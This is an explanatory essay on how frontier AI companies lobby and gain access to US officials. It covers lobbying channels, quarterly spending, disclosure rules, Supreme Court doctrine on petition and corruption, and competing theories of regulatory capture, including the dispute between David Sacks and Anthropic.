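# Frontier AI Companies' Access to Government Officials: Ordinary Lobbying or a Problem?

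## How AI companies reach government officials

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They deal constantly with the governments that buy, test and regulate their products. Their lobbyists meet with legislators, their engineers brief agencies on unreleased models, and some of their executives and investors help fund election campaigns. People disagree about whether this is normal business in a democracy or a danger to it, partly because they often have different kinds of contact in mind.

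On September 29, 2026, for example, executives of those five companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia reached an agreement at the White House. They promised to police the development of their own systems through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. The news site Infobae reported that President Trump called the pact morally binding, which does not imply legal force.

This was probably lobbying in the everyday sense, which is contact with officials meant to influence a law, a rule or some other government decision. Every company there had a large stake in what the White House did next. The executives certainly had access, meaning the chance to put their case directly to an official who can make or shape a decision, whether or not the case persuades anyone. Influence is harder to establish, because it means that the government did something it would not have done without the contact,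 and an outsider cannot tell that from the agreement alone. The executives may have avoided binding rules by offering promises, or the White House may have gotten promises from them that they would rather not have made.

Lobbying and access do not always occur together. A company can lobby without gaining access, for example by filing a comment that nobody reads, and its engineers can gain access without lobbying when an agency summons them to explain a model. Legal definitions of lobbying are also narrower than the everyday one and differ by country. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the group did not plan to lobby.

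### The channels

Paid lobbyists are the most familiar channel. Some are company employees, and others work for outside firms that sell their contacts and knowledge of procedure to many clients. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI between April and June 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty of them came from firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Firms also have specialties. For example, Anthropic hired one whose clients are mostly in health care around the time it launched a health care product (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026).

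Companies also lobby through trade associations, which collect dues from members and speak for the industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 91 lobbyists hired by the US Chamber of Commerce on AI issues in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. Associations do not always represent their members equally. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* that the group had ended up echoing whatever Nvidia said.

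Chief executives and other senior people also meet officials in person. The advantage is that both sides have the rank to make commitments on the spot. Contact can be frequent. Three people familiar with the communications of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told CBS News that Teter would speak to top officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

Companies also routinely draft bill text. A company's lawyers write a clause, or mark up one already in a bill, and send it to the legislator's staff, who may use it, change it or ignore it. Small wording choices can matter a lot. For example, if a rule applies only to models above a certain size, the size chosen determines which companies have to obey it. State and Federal Communications (2024), a firm that advises on lobbying compliance, lists drafting bill language among the work that counts toward a company's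 reported spending, alongside talking points and strategy meetings.

Testimony and written comments are mostly public. Executives and scientists answer questions before legislative committees, and agencies considering a rule invite written comments and usually publish them. This channel may be growing in importance. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes US oversight of AI as moving through "committees, consultations and comment periods" and away from a single sweeping federal rule. If so, companies with enough staff to answer every request have an advantage.

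Officials often want technical briefings and model testing as much as the company does. The company explains what a new model can do, sometimes before release, and may let officials run their own tests on it. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump has also signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review models before public release. Even if a company makes no request in a briefing, its staff get time with officials and some influence over what those officials learn first.

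Two other channels work more slowly. Companies hire former officials, who know how their old offices run and whom to call there. And in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, executives and investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and "dark money" groups tied to the industry, by the tally in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them; dark money groups do not disclose their donors.)

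### The officials

AI companies have no single regulator, so they deal with different offices on different issues. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS, that AI is at once an export-controlled technology like semiconductors, an infrastructure project like telecoms or power, a procurement matter like defense and a liability question like social media.

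Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session by October 2026, according to an American Action Forum count cited in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Few get far, and in Trump's second term the White House has largely set AI policy, as Axios observed. The president's advisers are therefore at least as valuable for AI companies to reach as a committee chair.

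The Commerce Department has power over the companies because it tests their models through CAISI and controls exports. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while the company rushed to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Pentagon is mainly a customer. It signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and within months the two were in a dispute over acceptable uses of the company's models in classified settings. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy.

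State legislatures have gone further than Congress on AI safety, so the companies lobby there too. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Outside the US, the companies mainly approach the European Commission and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Department's AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

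### What the companies spend

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their lobbying spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The closest firm figures for Google and Microsoft are from the previous quarter, but neither company's spending changes much. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026), which summarizes The Verge, reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has not spent less than $2 million in any quarter since 2021.

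| Federal lobbying, $ million | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.57 | usually above 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | about 1.4 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | nearly 2 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Since 2023, lobbying spending has grown much faster at the newcomers than at the established companies. In July to September 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, not far from what they spend now. Anthropic had just registered and spent $210,000 in all of 2023, by the Washington Examiner's count. It spent more than $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI started at $380,000 in 2023, according to a Financial Times count in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), and spent about $3.75 million in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia went from four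 lobbyists in 2022 to 34 in 2025. The most recent increases came quickly. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), which covered July to September 2025, still treated it as news that Anthropic and Nvidia had each passed $1 million in a quarter.

These are small sums for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic are both seeking valuations above a trillion dollars.

Published totals often disagree, and the largest discrepancy is for the quarter in the table. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the combined spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Different accounting methods can't explain the gap, because the three declared numbers have the same sum whatever method each company used. Infobae, which spotted the gap, blamed it on Nvidia reporting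 under a definition from the tax code while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public, which is a good reason not to make much of Nvidia's narrow lead over Anthropic.

More likely, POGO's total counts some money twice. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must include in its total everything it pays to outside lobbying firms. Those firms also report the same fees as income. If a company spends $1 million on its own staff and pays a firm $500,000, the company reports $1.5 million and the firm reports $500,000, so adding up every report that names the company gives $2 million. On this reading, about $1.7 million of POGO's figure is outside firms' fees counted a second time.

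The suggestion that POGO counted fees twice is an inference from the filing rules, but a Financial Times figure appears to have the same problem. The newspaper put OpenAI's spending at $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. OpenAI reported $560,000 for the first quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and did not pass $1 million in any quarter until 2026, so its own filings for that half-year cannot total much more than $1.5 million. If POGO did count the fees twice, its estimate that the three companies have spent $37 million since the start of 2024 is also too high. Its growth rates (up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on the year) should be more reliable, since the extra money would be in both periods being compared.

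Reported figures for Google's lobbying spending vary because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, including Google and YouTube, and not everyone adds them together. For January to March 2026, Fortune (2026) reports $4.13 million for Alphabet, while Axios reports $2.9 million for Google.

### What a filing contains

In its quarterly report, a company gives a good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000. It lists the general issue areas and specific issues it lobbied on, including any bill numbers, and the houses of Congress and federal agencies it contacted. It also names the lobbyists who did the work and, for those newly listed, any senior government or congressional posts they held in the previous 20 years.

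The companies' lobbying disclosures are fairly detailed. For July to September 2026, Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act (a bill that would let Congress block sales of AI chips to adversaries), Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data center developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. It reported contacting Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, and the Small Business Administration.

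A company does not have to state its position on a bill in its lobbying filings. Anthropic's entry for the AI Overwatch Act would look the same whether the company supported or opposed the bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that finding a company's position requires looking at public statements and other documents. Spending totals therefore do not show how much money went to each side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Nobody can check that claim against the filings, and POGO adds that some of the companies favor more oversight.

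The company also does not have to name the officials it met, say how often it met them, or attach any text it gave them. Chief executives' names rarely appear. If a chief executive flies to Washington to see an official about a contract, the company counts the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its reported spending, but it lists the executive as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time. Technical conversations that a government contract requires do not count as lobbying contacts. The company does not have to report what its lobbying achieved.

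### Four views

Observers interpret this activity in roughly four ways. Some see ordinary lobbying, in which companies explain their business to the officials who govern it, as hospitals and farmers do. Others see regulatory capture, in which the industry's influence over policymakers produces policy against the public interest. A third group argues that companies that believe their products could be dangerous have a duty to warn governments, and that they need access to officials to do so. A fourth sees the companies as the weaker party, seeking the favor of a government that can cancel their contracts, restrict their exports or keep a model off the market.

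## The view that this is ordinary lobbying

Washington lobbyists tend to describe the AI companies' dealings with government as normal business. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, quotes Joseph Hoefer, whose firm represents Amazon and Waymo, as saying that much of the work is companies trying to understand what is coming and "make sure they're not blindsided". According to PYMNTS, Tony Samp, who has lobbied for OpenAI, told the Financial Times that business once saw the government as a hindrance but increasingly sees it as a "key partner".

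The argument for this view does not depend on lobbyists, though they have an obvious interest in it. The argument is that companies have a right to put their case to government, and that meeting an official is not bribery. Officials need technical knowledge that the companies have. Lobbyists mostly help officials who already agree with them, so they seldom change anyone's mind. AI companies also oppose one another and spend much less on lobbying than older industries. If all of this is true, a senator's meeting with OpenAI's chief executive is no more remarkable than a meeting with the head of a hospital.

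### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Companies have First Amendment rights too, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a case about campaign spending. The majority also noted that Congress can require lobbyists to register and disclose their work but cannot ban lobbying.

The right to petition covers selfish requests too. A group of railroads once hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business, and the firm passed off its material as the spontaneous opinion of independent citizens. The truckers sued under antitrust law and won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Eastern R. Conference v. Noerr Motors* (1961). It held that companies do not break antitrust law merely by trying to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if they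 hope to destroy a competitor. A later ruling extended this protection to petitions to agencies and courts, but not to attempts to bar other businesses from access to them, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. An AI company would probably not break antitrust law by asking Congress for a rule that it can meet and its rivals cannot.

But the right to speak to officials does not oblige them to listen. Under a Minnesota law, administrators of the state's community colleges held formal policy talks with faculty only through the faculty's union. Twenty instructors outside the union sued for a place in the talks. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that government makes too many decisions, affecting too many people, for the Constitution to prescribe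 whom it must hear. Unless a statute provides otherwise, she wrote, "the State must be free to consult or not to consult whomever it pleases". Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted the outcome but thought this too sweeping. In his view, officials' freedom to choose whom they hear should depend on the kind of decision they are making.

Critics of the AI companies can cite *Knight* because it distinguishes the right to ask for a meeting from getting one. Congress cannot constitutionally stop OpenAI from asking, but that does not explain why OpenAI gets meetings when others do not. Defenders can cite the case too, because if officials may consult whomever they please, they may consult OpenAI. Citizens who dislike the choice can vote them out, which is the remedy O'Connor had in mind. That remedy works badly when voters do not know who got a meeting, and US lobbying reports do not list meetings.

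Some legal scholars make a more radical objection, that modern lobbying is contrary to the original right to petition. They argue that for much of US history, Congress gave every petition the same formal treatment, however few people had signed it and whether or not the signers could vote. A lobbyist's phone call to a friendly office involves no such process. Under *Knight*, courts have little room to restore the old practice, but Congress could do so by statute.

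### Help for officials who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mainly give free labor and information to legislators who already share their goals. On this account, lobbying is usually not the vote buying or persuasion that people often imagine.

Several facts count against vote buying. Neither side could enforce such a deal, so each would be tempted to cheat. Political action committees, which give campaign money on behalf of interest groups, give most to legislators who already agree with them, and their median contribution was well under $1,000. Thomas Stratmann estimated, in a study of farm groups' donations, that an extra $180 bought a vote on the 1985 farm bill. Think tanks and other groups with no campaign money to offer still get meetings regularly. Persuasion does not explain lobbying much better, because lobbyists spend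 most of their time with allies and seldom approach undecided legislators.

Hall and Deardorff base their own explanation on legislators' shortage of time. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist who shares the senator's aims then does 10 hours of useful work, such as researching a bill, which gives the office the equivalent of 110 hours. Its priorities are the same, so it still spends a tenth of its time on AI, which is now 11 hours. Its own staff can move nine hours to other subjects, and AI gains only one. If the office had already been spending half its time on AI, the same help would have added five hours. Lobbyists therefore gain the most by helping their most committed allies.

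This example treats the help as a simple gift, but Hall and Deardorff think it works more like a matching grant. A lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment or bargain with other members, so the senator's staff must put in time to make use of the help. If the lobbyist adds hours in proportion to the hours that staff spend on AI, each staff hour produces more progress on AI, while an hour spent on any other issue produces the same as before. For small amounts of help, each matched hour adds s + σ(1 − s) hours of work on the issue, where s is the share of its effort that the office already gives to the issue and σ measures how readily it trades one subject for another. Each hour of a simple gift adds only s. With s at 0.1 and σ at 1, each matched hour adds a full hour of work on AI. With σ at 2, it adds 1.9 hours, because staff leave other work to use the help.

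In this model, lobbyists work with allies who neither sell their votes nor need persuading. Lobbyists have little reason to mislead these allies, who have good reason to call them. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds sometimes, but mainly when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

Under this model, much of AI companies' contact with officials would look harmless. A company that wants tighter limits on AI chip exports might give a draft clause and a list of undecided colleagues to a senator who already wants the same limits. The company's help would not change the senator's vote, but without it there might be no bill.

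Hall and Deardorff themselves raise a problem with this argument, which is that help for allies determines which allies can act. If two senators hold opposite views on AI and only one has friends who can afford lobbyists, only that senator gets a finished bill. Other subjects may also get less attention, because staff who accept a lobbyist's help drop whatever was last on their list, and probably nobody will ever know what it was. Citizens are then represented unequally even though no senator has done anything wrong.

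Defenders can answer that public interest groups provide the same kind of help. Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome such groups if they bring good research, even without campaign money. Defenders can also answer that Congress could hire more staff, which would make legislators less dependent on outside help without silencing anyone. Both answers are reasonable, but businesses dominate federal lobbying, so public interest groups reduce the imbalance without removing it. Companies' help may crowd out legislators' other work or free time for it, depending on how far it acts as a matching grant rather than a gift, a question Hall and Deardorff leave open.

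### Access and bribery

US law does not treat access in itself as corruption. Bribery requires a *quid pro quo*, in which an official accepts something of value in exchange for an official act.

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations, meaning spending not coordinated with a candidate. The government had defended the ban partly as a way to prevent corruption. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that only *quid pro quo* corruption could justify such a limit, and that "Ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." He was discussing election advertising rather than lobbying. Kennedy accepted that some donors had given money to political parties to gain access to officials, but he set those donations aside because the case concerned independent spending.

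The Court dealt with access more directly in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Robert McDonnell, then governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company sold a supplement made from a compound found in tobacco. Williams wanted the state's universities to study the supplement. McDonnell arranged for Williams to meet state officials and hosted events for the company at the governor's mansion, and a jury convicted him of corruption.

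The justices unanimously vacated the convictions. They held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter before the government, such as whether a university will begin a study. Setting up a meeting, calling another official or hosting an event does not count by itself. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials arrange meetings for constituents all the time. If arranging a meeting could count as the official's part of a bribe, officials might hesitate to see a union worried about a plant closing because the union had once given to their campaign.

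Under *McDonnell*, a meeting can still be evidence of a corrupt bargain, and an official who takes gifts in exchange for pressing a colleague to make a decision still commits a crime. Roberts called the case "distasteful".

The Court kept its narrow idea of corruption in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), in which six justices struck down limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. According to the FEC's summary (2026), the majority rejected "undue influence" as a reason to limit political spending. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two others. According to Ballotpedia, she warned that a donor could now give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 given directly to the candidate.

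These rulings do not settle whether the AI companies' access is fair. The justices were deciding what government may forbid or punish, and there are good reasons to keep that narrow, since vague criminal laws let prosecutors choose their targets. An official can obey the law and still give one company ten meetings and its critics none. Some lawyers also dispute the Court's narrow definition of corruption. Wertheimer and Simon (2025) argue that Chief Justice Roberts and former Justice Kennedy knowingly misrepresented the Court's precedents, and that corruption used to include buying influence.

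Defenders have a good reply to the broadest form of this complaint. Kennedy argued that a theory of corruption based on favoritism or influence has no natural limit, because elected officials are supposed to favor people whose policies they support. Anyone who calls a company's access unfair faces the same problem and has to say what fair access would be. Showing that the company met an official is not enough. A complaint that officials refused to see a particular group, or that the company concealed a request, is specific enough to avoid this problem.

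### What officials need to know

AI companies know things about their models that officials cannot easily learn elsewhere, so officials often ask them for help. Congress has long relied on lobbyists in this way. Hall and Deardorff cite research finding that legislative offices often call like-minded lobbyists for help, and quote a senator who said lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would otherwise take hours of reading. Justice Kennedy made a similar point in *Citizens United*, writing that companies may be best placed to spot errors in what officials say.

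The worry is that a company explaining the risks of its own product has a reason to play some of them down, and that officials who need its explanation may be unable to judge it. Hall and Deardorff think that deception is uncommon, because lobbyists' interests are usually plain to see and a lobbyist who lies to one official can lose the trust of many others. This penalty works best when lies are exposed quickly. A made-up vote count is exposed as soon as members vote, but months may pass before anyone outside a company can test its overly rosy account of an unreleased model.

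Hall and Deardorff accept that misleading claims may reappear when allies agree on a goal but not on the policy to reach it. For example, a senator and a company may both want safety testing but disagree about who should do it. Officials' need for knowledge therefore gives them good reason to meet AI companies, and equally good reason to meet people who can check the companies' claims.

### Rivals and bigger spenders

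Many defenders of lobbying argue that competition among lobbyists corrects its biases. Nick Allard's *Lobbying is an Honorable Profession* (2008) has the subtitle "the Right to Petition and the Competition to be Right". AI companies do have real policy disagreements. Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad, for example, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. An official who hears both companies should learn the weak points in each case.

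However, the subsidy model undermines this argument. Hall and Deardorff say that groups take different sides of an issue but that each side works with its own allies. If lobbyists mostly help their allies, opposing companies rarely lobby the same office. Each office then hears the side it already favored, so the conflict between companies does not correct officials' information.

Rivals may also agree on what matters most to them. Companies that disagree about chip exports would all lose from a law banning them from training larger models. Antitrust law allows them to lobby together against it, as the railroads did against the truckers. The companies' joint promises at the White House in September 2026 show that they can act together when it suits them.

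Defenders can reply that farmers and hospitals also unite against laws that would hurt them all, and that AI companies face plenty of opposition from outside the industry. More than 500 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS, almost twice as many as in the same months of 2023. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026, including universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups. Not all of these counterbalance the AI companies, though, since some hired lobbyists to help them sell AI tools to the government.

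The last part of the argument is that AI companies are far from the biggest lobby in Washington by spending. Drug makers and their trade groups reported more than $300 million of federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that totals the filings. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $17 million in April to June 2026, a rate of less than $70 million a year, and several of them lobby on much besides AI.

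The gap is smaller when the comparison includes everyone who lobbies on AI. Outside lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, according to the Bloomberg Government analysis that Oprysko cites. Spending is also a poor measure of access. In that quarter Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to government, paid outside lobbying firms $610,000, while Anthropic paid $490,000 and OpenAI $330,000. Yet Coretsu, unlike the other two, was not part of the White House agreement.

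## The view that it leads to regulatory capture

Critics who allege regulatory capture object to the results of lobbying. A company can lobby legally, honestly and cheaply and still get a policy that serves it at the public's expense, so most arguments for treating AI lobbying as ordinary don't rebut the charge. The charge is also harder to prove than a complaint about meetings or money, because critics have to show both that a policy is bad and that the industry caused it.

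### What counts as capture

The modern idea of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler thought that industries often want to be regulated and that most people misunderstood the purpose of regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The main benefit is protection from competition. A government can fix prices, limit who may enter a trade and restrict substitute products, which companies can rarely do alone. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline onto the major US routes since its creation in 1938.

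The people who pay for such rules seldom fight them, a point Dickinson takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule costs every American one dollar a year and splits the money equally among five companies. Each company gains about $68 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while a person who loses a dollar has little reason to lobby against it.

Stigler's theory fits strict rules that keep newcomers out, but it fits less well when an industry fights regulation, as tobacco companies did. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) also covers such cases as "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules below what the public interest requires.

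Carpenter and Moss also thought that people alleged capture too easily, so they set a minimum standard of proof. An accuser should say what the public interest requires, in enough detail for others to dispute it. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

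They also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has weakened the rules but they still do more good than harm, so the sensible response is to repair them. The distinction matters for AI because some people who predict capture conclude that governments should write no AI rules. Dickinson comes close to that view, arguing that the largest technology companies will shape any law written for their technology and that older general law, such as the law on fraud and injury, can do most of the regulating.

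*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) condenses this literature into a definition of capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they lobbied for. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues do not require intent, so a company could capture a policy by sincerely giving officials bad advice.

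### What experts thought in 2024

Wei and colleagues used the definition in a study of US policy on general-purpose AI, for which they held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

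| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or famous people | 7 |
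| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events, friendly relations | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and the like | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Agenda-setting ranked above lobbying, which makes influence hard to track through lobbying reports, because a company can set an agenda without asking for anything. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. One think tank executive said that announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't necessarily harmful, since self-regulation can be useful.

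The numbers show how many of the experts interviewed thought a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random. The interviews also covered only harmful influence, so they could not have shown that companies improve policy overall.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that capture has happened while the debate is still going on. There was also little to capture, because no government in the US, UK or EU was yet enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI.

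A majority of interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had no reason to build regulatory barriers before they had successful products to protect. The other, an economist, thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars.

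Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic now have very successful products to protect. The economist's point holds up better for startups that train large models from scratch, but many startups now build on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A rule on open models could hurt them. Election money has also become a major channel of influence since early 2024, when only four interviewees thought donations were important.

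The fear of weak rules looks better founded than it did, at least in the US. President Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing models before release is voluntary, and so are the commitments that six companies made at the White House that September. But Congress passes few laws on anything, and Trump opposed strict AI rules on principle. Capture would produce weak policy, but so would a government that dislikes regulation, even without lobbying.

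### Counting mechanisms in the news

A larger study with an angrier tone, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five groups. They include lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and the revolving door, but also breaking existing laws, hyping technology, "playing victim" and governments adopting the industry's way of describing an issue. The researchers then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

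Of the 100 articles, 25 were drawn at random from articles the researchers had already collected because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The totals therefore depend heavily on which articles were included.

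Two researchers labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal for this kind of judgment, but another pair could easily have reached a different total.

Even a perfect count of instances would not measure how much capture exists. Each instance is a report of conduct, but Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires that the conduct result in a bad policy. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, may have had no effect on any rule. Birhane and colleagues quote a looser definition from the scholar Sidney Shapiro, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favor, whether or not the public gains from them.

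Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Yet they conclude by describing the breadth and depth of regulatory capture and urging policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. They may be right, but their count does not establish this. The study is more useful as a catalog of things to look for and a record of the arguments companies make. The most common argument, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

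### Strict rules or weak ones

People who accuse AI companies of capture often mean opposite things. Some say the companies want strict rules that only they can meet, while others say the companies want weak rules or none.

David Sacks has been the loudest in charging that AI companies seek strict rules for their own advantage, and his main target is Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science council. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's admiring account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open models stolen property, because American startups such as Cursor build on them, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition",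 according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. He attributed the idea to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and called it a "DMV for AI" where new models would wait in line for approval.

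On September 12, Amodei published an essay asking for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were already alone at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He said that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, that would prove they were after regulatory capture (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

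*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 opinion column in Townhall, argues that audits burden small companies more than large ones because an audit costs roughly the same whoever commissions it. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so it falls mostly on the companies with the most users. The column notes that Amodei's essay does not mention liability. It also points out that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei suggested, moves in the same circles as Anthropic's staff and investors.

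This theory is coherent and partly persuasive. A rule that excused companies from lawsuits once they had passed an audit would substantially benefit the largest developers. An evaluator with close ties to the company it evaluates is a problem whatever the company's motives.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but such an agreement between the two leading competitors might violate antitrust law. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would need an antitrust waiver as much as one that wanted a cartel, so the request is weak evidence of motive. The fixed-cost argument also depends on who has to pay. If a rule covers only the largest models, most startups are exempt, and the companies most at risk are those close behind the leaders, such as Meta.

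The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A self-serving request that the government rejects is at most attempted capture.

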